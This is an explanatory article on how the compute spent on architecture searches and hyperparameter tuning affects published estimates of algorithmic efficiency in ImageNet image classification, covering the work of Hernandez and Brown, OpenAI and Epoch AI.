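# Accounting for search and tuning compute in estimates of vision training efficiency

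## What counts as the cost of training a vision model

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories. Since 2012, the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer tunes step by step on labelled example images. The amount of arithmetic this takes, called training compute, is a common measure of the resources needed to make a network. Newer designs need far less compute to reach a given accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the amount needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it came from better methods rather than faster chips.

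The 44-fold figure counts only final-run compute, the operations used to train the finished network once, and leaves out every earlier experiment. For the 2012 network, those experiments were largely one graduate student's trials. For EfficientNet, the 2019 network at the other end of the comparison, they included an automated search through candidate designs, which also used compute. That search could be counted as ordinary compute, which would mean that part of the 44-fold gain came from running more hardware. It could also be counted as part of algorithmic progress, or as an input to research, like a researcher's working hours, that produces algorithmic progress but is separate from it. The measured rate of progress depends a good deal on which of these is chosen.

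The question also arises for language models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a somewhat higher share of the computation performed.

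### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs that paid online workers sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, and separate images for validation and testing. Efficiency estimates for vision usually refer to this subset, which people often call ImageNet too.

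Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five best guesses does. The organisers explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they used top-5 accuracy because they could afford to label only one object per image. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the label is "dog", a network that first answers "sofa" isn't really wrong, and five guesses give it a fair chance to name the dog too. Papers often report error instead, which is 100% minus accuracy.

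AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it. It became the usual baseline because so much later work followed from it. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest that year, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

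Krizhevsky and his co-authors got the 15.3% error by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. One AlexNet alone had an error of 18.2%, or 81.8% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown trained their own copy from public code and got 79.1% accuracy, which is what "AlexNet-level" means in their estimate. Some of the gap probably comes from testing, because they showed the network one crop of each image, while the original team averaged over ten. AlexNet's training compute is therefore a little ambiguous even without counting search, but by convention it means the compute used to train one network once.

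### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts operations:

training compute = operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set. "Operations per image" refers to the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into a prediction. The factor of 3 is there because training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. For each layer, the backward pass computes how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its inputs. Each of these computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the two passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats this as a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in practice.

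OpenAI applied the method to AlexNet in its 2018 analysis of training compute. The forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), which is 1.5 billion operations. Over 1.2 million images and 90 epochs:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

OpenAI's own figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, a difference small enough to be rounding.

The second method starts from the hardware:

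training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. At 33% utilisation, 5.5 days of training comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is very close for an estimate built from entirely different inputs.

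Estimates of compute based on GPU time can be inaccurate because utilisation is usually a guess. OpenAI assumed a third and aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI recommends 40% for networks other than language models, but its own tests of image networks on single GPUs ranged from 30% to 75%. This matters particularly for search compute, which researchers tend to report in GPU-days. Converting GPU-days into a number of operations requires knowing which chip was used and guessing its utilisation.

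Sources also differ on whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. OpenAI and Epoch AI count it as two, and chip makers usually do the same when they state peak speeds. Vision papers usually count it as one, as *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) points out. fvcore, a software tool that counts a network's operations, also counts it as one, and the documentation in Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* says that a flop (a floating-point operation) is "not a well-defined concept".

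Hernandez and Brown follow the vision convention of counting a multiply-add as one operation. They list AlexNet's training at 266.1, in a column headed "teraflop/s-days". Multiplying 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image by a factor of 3, 1.28 million images and 90 epochs gives 2.66 × 10¹⁷, so the heading is wrong and the column is in units of 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. Counting each multiply-add as two operations doubles the figure to 5.3 × 10¹⁷, in line with OpenAI's two estimates. The 44-fold ratio doesn't change, because the same convention applies to both networks. But if search compute is worked out from GPU time, which counts a multiply-add as two operations, and compared with a saving worked out from a vision paper, which counts it as one, the search looks twice as large as it was relative to the saving.

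### Architecture searches and hyperparameter sweeps

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically proposes network designs, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

For example, if a network is a chain of six layers and each layer can be one of four types, the search space contains 4⁶, or 4,096, designs. The simplest search strategy is to draw, say, 100 of them at random. An evolutionary strategy makes small changes to the best designs found so far, while a reinforcement-learning strategy trains a second program to propose designs, rewarding it when they score well. The simplest way to score a design is to train it in full and test it on unseen images.

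Most of the compute in a search goes to scoring candidate designs. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) gives a figure of 4 GPU-hours to train each candidate fully on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Training most candidates only partly cut the average to 19 minutes, and sharing one set of weights among all candidates cut it to 0.8 minutes. At those rates, scoring the 100 designs in the toy case would take 400 GPU-hours with full training, about 32 GPU-hours with partial training, or 80 minutes with shared weights. Both shortcuts give noisier scores. When the winning design is meant for ImageNet, even full training on CIFAR-10 is a shortcut, known as a proxy task, in which a smaller dataset or shorter run stands in for the real one during the search.

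A hyperparameter sweep keeps the design fixed and varies settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Hernandez and Brown ran one on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They tried three starting learning rates and three amounts by which the rate falls over training, or nine combinations in a full grid. The best was the default they had started from. If all nine ran to the end, the sweep used as much compute as nine final runs. The published comparison counts less than one run for ResNet-18, because it includes only the epochs needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The default came from public example code, so it also benefited from any tuning other people had already done, which used compute too.

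Even researchers who report a search cost seldom report all of it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), in which a language model writes the candidate designs as code, reports a total of $988 for 17 tasks, including $220 for the language model. That total covers the main run on each task but excludes repeated runs and ablations (experiments with a component removed).

### Three ways to charge for a search

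F is the compute used in the final run, S is the compute used in the search, and n is the number of training runs that use the search's result. S can also include the compute used for tuning.

One rule is to ignore search and tuning compute. Hernandez and Brown do this and list it among their main limitations. They note that the omission can bias estimates in either direction, because architecture searches widen the gap between the final run's compute and the total, while some other improvements make networks less sensitive to their settings and so reduce the tuning they need.

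Another rule is to attribute F + S to a single result. OpenAI applied this rule in 2018 to an early and very large architecture search. It multiplied the roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train one candidate by the 12,800 candidates in the search, and got 1.9 × 10²¹. That is about 4,000 times AlexNet's figure, although each candidate took less compute to train than AlexNet.

The remaining rule divides the search compute S equally among the n runs that use its result, so each run is assigned its own compute F plus S/n, the amortised cost. With n = 1, this is the same as assigning the whole search to one result, and as n grows, it approaches ignoring S. The disagreement is therefore about n, which is hard to know because anyone can train a published design again without telling its inventors.

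A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ between counting rules. Suppose an older design needs 10 units of compute to reach some accuracy, while a design found through a 600-unit search needs 4. For now, the example assumes that developing the older design took no compute.

| Rule | Older design | Searched design | Apparent change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore S | 10 | 4 | 2.5 times better |
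| F + S, one run | 10 | 604 | 60 times worse |
| F + S/n, with n = 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 times better |

Somewhere between one run and a thousand, the search pays for itself. To find the point, compare totals. Over n runs the older design costs S_old + n × F_old, and the searched one costs S_new + n × F_new. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the break-even number:

n* = (S_new − S_old) / (F_old − F_new)

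In the example, that is 600 / 6, or 100 runs. The formula assumes that both designs reach the same accuracy and that the new one takes less compute to train. If it doesn't, no number of runs will make up for the compute spent on the search. *NOWS* (2025), on speeding up the numerical solution of equations with neural networks, uses the same arithmetic when it divides the one-time preparation time for the network by the time saved on each solve.

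The formula includes S_old because designing networks by hand also took compute. Krizhevsky and his co-authors report that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns) made the network worse, that they chose several constants by checking results on validation images, and that they adjusted the learning rate by hand during training. Each such finding needs at least one more training run, and usually several, but they don't report the compute for these runs. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Krizhevsky spent about a year changing the network's parameters and retraining it on a computer with two GPUs.

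If those two GPUs had run without a break for the whole year, they could have completed about 66 training runs of five and a half days each, which puts a rough ceiling of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations on Krizhevsky's tuning. The true figure is presumably lower, unless he also used other machines. The ceiling is under 2% of the 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in the 12,800-candidate search, so leaving it out would hardly change the break-even number. But his tuning could have used more compute than a search of a few hundred GPU-hours. Later hand-designed networks, from laboratories with far more hardware, may have had a much bigger S_old, but it usually went unrecorded. A count of operations also omits the year of Krizhevsky's own work, which is what an automated search is meant to replace.

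Whether to include S_old also depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone deciding today whether to run a new search can set it to zero, because that compute is gone whatever they decide. Someone measuring how much methods improved between 2012 and 2019 needs to include it, because counting EfficientNet's search but only AlexNet's final run would compare one model's total compute with part of the other's.

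## OpenAI's compute trend and its 44-fold efficiency estimate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a study of how much compute the largest training runs used, counts the compute of an entire architecture search as if all of it had trained one model. Danny Hernandez worked on both that study and the 44-fold estimate published two years later, for which he and Brown counted only a searched network's final training run. Either choice can make sense on its own, but combining them is riskier, and Hernandez and Brown did multiply the compute trend by an efficiency gain.

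### The search inside the compute trend

OpenAI's chart shows the compute used for fifteen labelled results from 2012 onwards, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took 1,860 (Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). Dividing the second figure by the first gives OpenAI's headline result, that compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold. The doubling time was 3.4 months.

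OpenAI wanted to measure the compute "used to train a single model", because it thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Its entry for neural architecture search doesn't fit that description. The entry refers to *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which used a small network, the controller, to generate designs one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of a layer's filters. Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and rewarded the controller according to the candidate's accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. They trained 800 candidates at a time on 800 GPUs, and 12,800 in all.

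OpenAI estimated the compute both by counting operations and from hardware time:

12,800 networks × 50 epochs × 50,000 images × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations ≈ 22 petaflop/s-days

800 GPUs × 4.2 × 10¹² operations per second × 33% utilisation × 28 days ≈ 31 petaflop/s-days

Dividing the 2016 search's compute among its 12,800 candidates gives about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days each by operation count, or 0.0024 by hardware time. Both figures are less than half of AlexNet's, so the search would have appeared below the 2012 network on the chart if OpenAI had kept to its single-model definition.

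The operation count may be too high. It is based on 10 billion multiply-adds per image, but the best network that Zoph and Le found without strides or pooling (two ways of shrinking the image between layers) had 4.2 million weights. Using every weight at all 1,024 positions of a 32 × 32 image would take about 4.3 billion multiply-adds. Many candidates were also shallower than that network, because the search began with 6 layers and added 2 more after every 1,600 candidates. The error is probably within the factor of two or three that OpenAI allowed for.

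However, the operation count leaves out some of the work. After the search, Zoph and Le ran a small grid search over the learning rate and three other settings, then trained the best version to convergence. They also ran two sets of CIFAR-10 experiments, one with fixed strides and one in which the controller chose them, and the 12,800 figure seems to describe only one set. The search produced a network with a 3.65% error rate, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best of a similar type and 1.05 times as fast, so it saved very little later compute relative to what it used.

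OpenAI had a reason to include the search. Its study was partly about how many chips researchers could usefully apply to one result, and it listed architecture search, along with very large training batches, among the methods that had raised this limit. Candidate networks train independently, so a search can use hundreds of chips at once, which a single small network can't. On this view, the compute behind the result is that of the whole search.

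But OpenAI didn't apply that view to the other entries. It ignored ensembles, so AlexNet's figure is for one network, although the competition entry averaged seven. AlphaGo Zero's figure also leaves out earlier experiments. Carey's rough guess is that the final run cost about $3 million in compute and the whole project $3 million to $10 million, so counting the whole project might multiply the figure by up to about three.

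The inconsistency has little effect on the trend. The 300,000-fold figure depends only on AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaGo Zero used more than 80 times as much compute as the search. The search wasn't the largest entry for 2016, since OpenAI put Google's translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days. That number is uncertain because OpenAI multiplied the hardware estimate by about 32 to allow for a production model trained on far more data. Without the adjustment, the system would come to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Dropping the search might shift the fitted 3.4-month doubling time slightly, since the search is one of fifteen points.

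### How Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency

Hernandez and Brown trained public implementations of all but one of the sixteen architectures they studied, the exception being EfficientNet. Most of the code and settings came from the examples supplied with PyTorch, a common neural network library. For each network, they recorded how many epochs it took to match their AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy, then calculated the compute by counting operations.

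Many newer networks did badly on this test. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 used more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-50 used a bit less than half as much as AlexNet. Their designers wanted higher accuracy, for which a large network makes more sense. The 44-fold trend includes only the networks that set a new record for efficiency. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public repository set up to track such records.

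| Network | Date | Designed by | Epochs needed | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Total (10¹⁵ multiply-adds) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | hand | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | hand | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | hand | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | hand | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
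| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | hand | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | search | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The gains came from less arithmetic per image, fewer epochs, or both. GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but about an eleventh of the epochs. The ShuffleNets save mainly on arithmetic per image. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of the EfficientNet family, halves the arithmetic per image and cuts the epochs from 90 to 4, for a combined 44-fold reduction in training compute. Hernandez and Brown report that efficiency doubled every 16 months. They note that Moore's law (the historical doubling of transistor density every two years) would have made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years.

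A real teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations. In that unit, the values in OpenAI's repository are 3.1 for AlexNet, 0.12 for ShuffleNet v2 and 0.069 for EfficientNet-B0. A multiply-add still counts as one operation rather than two in these values, which is most of the reason AlexNet's total is equivalent to 0.0031 petaflop/s-days there but is 0.0054 in the 2018 study.

With multiply-adds counted the same way for both, the 12,800-candidate search used as much compute as training EfficientNet-B0 to AlexNet's accuracy about 160,000 times. Taking each number as published would give 320,000. (Zoph and Le's search didn't produce EfficientNet, so neither number is a break-even estimate.)

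Hernandez and Brown acknowledged leaving out search and tuning. They wrote that a quantitative analysis of the effects "would be very informative" but was beyond the scope of their paper. OpenAI repeated the limitation in its announcement of the result, but not the call for an analysis.

### How much of the gain depends on the search

EfficientNet-B0 is the only searched network among the record-holders, so its contribution can be measured separately. The hand-designed ShuffleNet v2 had already reached a 25-fold efficiency gain by June 2018, and EfficientNet-B0 improved on that by a factor of 1.8. This improvement accounts for about 0.8 of the 5.5 total doublings, or 15%, but less than 2% of the total compute saved per training run, because little was left to save by 2018.

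The doubling time is the length of the period divided by the number of doublings, which is log₂ of the gain. The doubling times below are for the main cases and use the repository's dates.

| Case | Gain | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0 | 44 | 83.8 | 15.4 months |
| Stop at ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018 | 25 | 72.9 | 15.7 months |
| Hold ShuffleNet v2's gain flat until May 2019 | 25 | 83.8 | 18.1 months |

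A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six gains gives a doubling time of 15.8 months, which may be where the published figure of 16 comes from. Fitting it again without EfficientNet-B0 also gives 15.8 months, because that network, which was found by search, lies almost exactly on the trend line of the hand-designed ones.

Holding the gain flat is the harshest of these tests because it assumes that no hand-designed network would have set a record in the 11 months after ShuffleNet v2. Such a gap is quite plausible, since no network in the study improved on GoogLeNet for 31 months, from September 2014 to April 2017. Even under this assumption, the doubling time rises only to 18 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which used a different method, estimated about 9 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4. The choice of method therefore matters more here than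 the inclusion of one searched network.

This test addresses whether the search contributed to the measured efficiency. It doesn't show that the search used little compute, and the 25-fold figure also omits the compute used in designing ShuffleNet by hand.

The search doesn't account for all of the 1.8-fold step either. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable; residual connections, which let a signal bypass layers; sparser connections; better-chosen network sizes; and architecture search. They didn't isolate each one experimentally, and they warn that such gains may not combine in a simple way. They roughly split ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain into a factor of at least 4.3 from sparsity, the gain GoogLeNet had achieved, and a remaining factor of 5.8 from batch normalisation and residual connections.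 When they tried training a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it didn't learn at all.

EfficientNet's training recipe also differed from that of the other networks. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) attribute the network's results to better architectures, better scaling and "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet". They used a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and a learned policy for altering the training images, while Hernandez and Brown trained the other networks with a plain recipe. This could bias the comparison either way, since heavy alteration of images often slows learning in the first few epochs.

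EfficientNet-B0 does 2.8 times as much arithmetic per image as ShuffleNet v2, but it needs 4 epochs instead of 20 to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which produces the 1.8-fold saving. Yet Tan and Le's search objective combined accuracy with operations per image and had no explicit term for the number of epochs. If the search scored candidates after short training runs, it would still have favoured models that train quickly. If it didn't, the saving was mostly a by-product of the search.

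### The same comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown also made what they call a shallow investigation of a higher target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They report a 10-fold efficiency gain, with a doubling time of 17 months, close to the one for AlexNet-level accuracy. They took this as some reassurance that the rate of improvement doesn't depend much on the accuracy chosen.

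Here, though, the search's contribution can't be separated from the rest of the gain. The only later network they measured was EfficientNet-B1, a slightly enlarged B0, so the whole 10-fold gain is between a hand-designed network and one based on a searched design. They measured no intermediate hand-designed network, such as ShuffleNet, to show how much efficiency had improved through hand design alone.

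Results in Tan and Le's paper suggest that hand design had achieved part of the efficiency gain. They made MobileNet v2, a hand-designed network, four times as deep, and it reached 76.8% top-1 accuracy with 1.2 billion multiply-adds per image. ResNet-50 used 4.1 billion, about 3.4 times as many, to reach 76.0%. The saving in training compute could be larger or smaller, depending on how many epochs each network needs.

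The 10-fold figure is also hard to reproduce. EfficientNet-B1 took 71 epochs to reach the target, at 0.70 billion multiply-adds per image. If ResNet-50 took the usual 90 epochs, the ratio is:

(90 × 4.1) / (71 × 0.70) ≈ 7.4

OpenAI's repository lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-B1, a ratio of about 23, but it states a factor of 10. The calculation gives 0.75 when it omits the factor of 3 for forward and backward passes, and including that factor lowers the ratio to between 7 and 8. The repository also dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, eleven months before the paper appeared. Correcting the date shortens the period, while correcting the compute reduces the gain. These changes have opposite effects on the doubling time, and together they leave it at roughly 14 months. The broad conclusion still holds, but this second measurement is much weaker than the first and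 depends entirely on a searched network.

### Tuning inside the measurement

A change to the learning-rate schedule affected the measurements more than architecture search, the most visible kind of uncounted experiment. PyTorch's examples lowered the learning rate in steps, cutting it by a factor of 10 after 30 epochs. Accuracy jumps after such a cut, and Hernandez and Brown noticed that many networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31. They replaced the steps with a smooth decline, which made little difference to final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, compared with the searched network's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2.

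With the smooth schedule, GoogLeNet needed 8 epochs and was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. If it was one of the networks that had needed 31 epochs with the stepped schedule, it would have been only 1.1 times as efficient under that schedule. On the same assumption, ShuffleNet v2's gain would have been 16-fold instead of 25-fold. Some of the progress dated to September 2014 may therefore depend on a schedule that Hernandez and Brown chose more than five years later.

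AlexNet kept its original stepped schedule. This was arguably reasonable because AlexNet had to reach its own final accuracy, while the other networks only had to pass that level on the way to a higher one. Their published settings were chosen for the best final result rather than fast early progress. Hernandez and Brown argue that more tuning for AlexNet-level accuracy could only have increased the later networks' gains. For example, they improved ResNet-50's efficiency 2.1 times by shrinking it to a size better suited to the task.

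The baseline also includes training that added little accuracy. OpenAI's AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the other 28. If the original team had stopped at epoch 62 in 2012, the overall efficiency gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 17 months. That changes the result almost as much as removing EfficientNet does. However, the public copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original, which would make the baseline look more efficient than it was and so understate the gain.

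EfficientNet's figures also involved some tuning. Hernandez and Brown didn't train the model themselves, but its lead author, Mingxing Tan, sent them points from its learning curves and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. The standard recipe had 5 epochs of warm-up, and the run behind the 44-fold figure had 1.

With only 4 epochs in the whole measurement, this could matter a lot. EfficientNet-B0 would lose its advantage over ShuffleNet v2 if it needed more than about 7 epochs:

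(20 × 0.14) / 0.39 ≈ 7.2 epochs

Four more epochs of warm-up would do that if the network learned nothing during them. It presumably learns something, so the delay would be shorter, but Hernandez and Brown don't report the number for the standard recipe. Rounding to whole epochs could also introduce error. The overall gain would be 59-fold at 3 epochs and 36-fold at 5.

A better schedule is an algorithmic improvement in the sense that anyone can copy it and use it without extra compute. But someone has to find it by training networks and comparing the curves, just as someone has to find an architecture. Hernandez and Brown don't report how much compute they used for this. It was probably small compared with a large search, but the benefit was larger, so the size of a measured gain is a poor guide to how much experiment compute went into it.

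### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Hernandez and Brown combine their result with the 2018 trend to estimate effective compute, which credits later training runs both for using more operations and for getting more out of each one. Between 2012 and 2018, they estimate, the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million-fold

They call this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They ask the reader to imagine scaling up the training methods of 2012 until they match the models of 2018. Scaling up can include more compute, a larger network, more data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". By that definition, tuning an old design counts as part of what using old methods requires. They don't discuss whether an architecture search would count as "more clever".

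An obvious objection is that the two factors come from different fields, since the 300,000-fold increase ends with a program that plays Go and the 25-fold gain is in image classification. Hernandez and Brown accept that vision may not be typical, but think 25 is more likely too low than too high. They estimate that machine translation became 61 times as efficient in three years. They also argue that the first system to do something new may already be far more efficient than a scaled-up older method would have been, a gain that a comparison starting from AlexNet misses.

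Search compute can also be counted twice. Suppose a laboratory trains a hand-designed network with 1 unit of compute. Later it spends 99 units on a search and 1 unit on training the network it finds, which is twice as efficient. The final training run uses as much compute as before but achieves twice as much per operation, so effective compute has doubled. Counting all 100 units as training compute and multiplying by the efficiency gain would instead give a 200-fold increase, because the search would be included both as compute and through the better design it produced.

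There are two consistent ways to do the calculation. One multiplies growth in final-run compute by the efficiency gain measured on final runs, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. The other uses total compute to measure both growth and efficiency. Total compute rose 100-fold, but 100 units now achieve what 2 units would have achieved with the old method, so efficiency by this measure fell to a fiftieth, and 100 × 1/50 is again 2. The error comes from multiplying compute growth measured one way by efficiency measured the other way.

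The 7.5-million-fold estimate doesn't count compute twice. Its compute factor runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, neither of which is an architecture search. For the efficiency factor, Hernandez and Brown used the 25-fold gain from ShuffleNet v2 because the compute trend stopped in 2018, before EfficientNet came out. The estimate still leaves out the compute used for experiments behind all of these systems, which is a separate problem.

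Someone who restricts both factors to vision to answer the objection about different fields could easily make this error. The largest vision entry with a worked figure in OpenAI's appendix is Zoph and Le's search, at 22 petaflop/s-days, about 4,100 times AlexNet's compute. Multiplying that by EfficientNet's 44 gives an increase of roughly 180,000-fold, but this counts search as training compute and then counts the benefit of searching as efficiency. Using the largest single vision model in the appendix, Xception at 5.0 petaflop/s-days, and the hand-designed ShuffleNet v2 gives about 23,000-fold.

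## Epoch AI's regression, which leaves out searched models

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, excludes models that involve architecture search, so its trend should contain no searched networks, unlike Hernandez and Brown's, which contains one. Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for 124 image classifiers and fitted an equation that separates the effect of more compute and data from the effect of better methods. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every nine months, compared with 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Excluding searched models removes one source of uncounted compute, but the tuning of the remaining models still affects the estimate.

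### How the regression works

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset that Thompson and colleagues had assembled in 2020. All the models had been tested on ImageNet, and they took at most three from each paper. Most papers don't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the compute of each final run, mostly by counting operations. They left out later re-implementations of older models, partly because they found the reported accuracies unreliable.

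The equation treats top-1 accuracy as the product of two terms:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted coefficients, they are:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

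The regression measures compute and number of images as multiples of AlexNet's values, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. That leaves C = 0.889 and D = 1.783, which gives a predicted accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, compared with AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the terms multiply, too little compute or too little data limits accuracy, however much there is of the other.

The year coefficients represent algorithmic progress. If two models used the same compute and the same number of images but one came out a year later, the equation gives the later one a value of C that is 0.159 higher. Doubling the compute raises C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The doubling time is the time that progress takes to add the same amount:

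0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years ≈ 8 months

The published doubling time of 8.95 months is the mean over many bootstrap refits of the equation, each to a random resample of the dataset. The mean is probably higher than 8 months because the year coefficient is close to zero in some resamples, which makes the doubling time very long. The coefficient's 95% interval runs from 0.028 to 0.212.

The interval for the doubling time is wide, at roughly 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing between 10-fold and 1.4-fold a year. Newer models tended to use more compute, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its compute. Erdil and Besiroglu also report that quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate a changing one, and they warn against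 reading the result as evidence that the pace was steady.

They used Shapley values to divide the credit for accuracy gains. This method changes the year, compute and data one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement that follows each change. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger network from 2022, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2022) summary of the study, rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The compute share covers only final runs. If experiments led to a better design, the benefit is included in the algorithms' share, but the compute used for the experiments isn't counted.

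Epoch AI has since used this study's estimate as the baseline in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting AI development. The estimate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 2.5, or one doubling every nine months.

### The objection to fixed accuracy thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu object that Hernandez and Brown's result depends heavily on the accuracy they chose as the target, which was AlexNet's. If the target is easy, an old design can reach it with a little more compute, so new designs seem to save little. If it is hard, the old design may need an enormous amount of compute, and the saving looks almost unlimited. They illustrate this with the time in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halves:

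| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that threshold-based estimates might vary by around a factor of ten, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. The other four rows differ by a factor of only 1.4.

The halving times also seem to come from the fitted equation rather than from networks trained to each accuracy. With AlexNet's number of images, the published coefficients give 7.6 to 7.7 months at 60% and 7.4 to 7.5 months at 70%, depending on the year. In the equation, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), however much compute a model uses. For a model trained on ImageNet alone, that ceiling is 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022. A target of 88% is therefore out of reach until about 2023, when the compute needed drops from infinity to a finite number. The 0.67-month figure probably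 reflects this ceiling more than changes in vision research. The objection is still right in principle, because some old designs can't reach modern accuracies, but the table is weak evidence for the size of the problem.

It also doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they chose an easy target. But at 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the table gives 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16.

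Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have hidden some of the progress. Faster software shortens training, but it doesn't change the number of operations, and both studies mostly counted operations. A difference in training settings seems more likely to matter. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with similar, plain settings, while Erdil and Besiroglu used published accuracies, which different research teams had obtained with their own settings. If those settings improved over the decade, the regression counts the improvement as algorithmic progress.

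### What the exclusion removes

The only reason Erdil and Besiroglu give for leaving out searched models is that these probably have "much different scaling behavior" from other models. They don't mention the compute used in the searches, list the excluded models, or define what it means for a model to involve a search.

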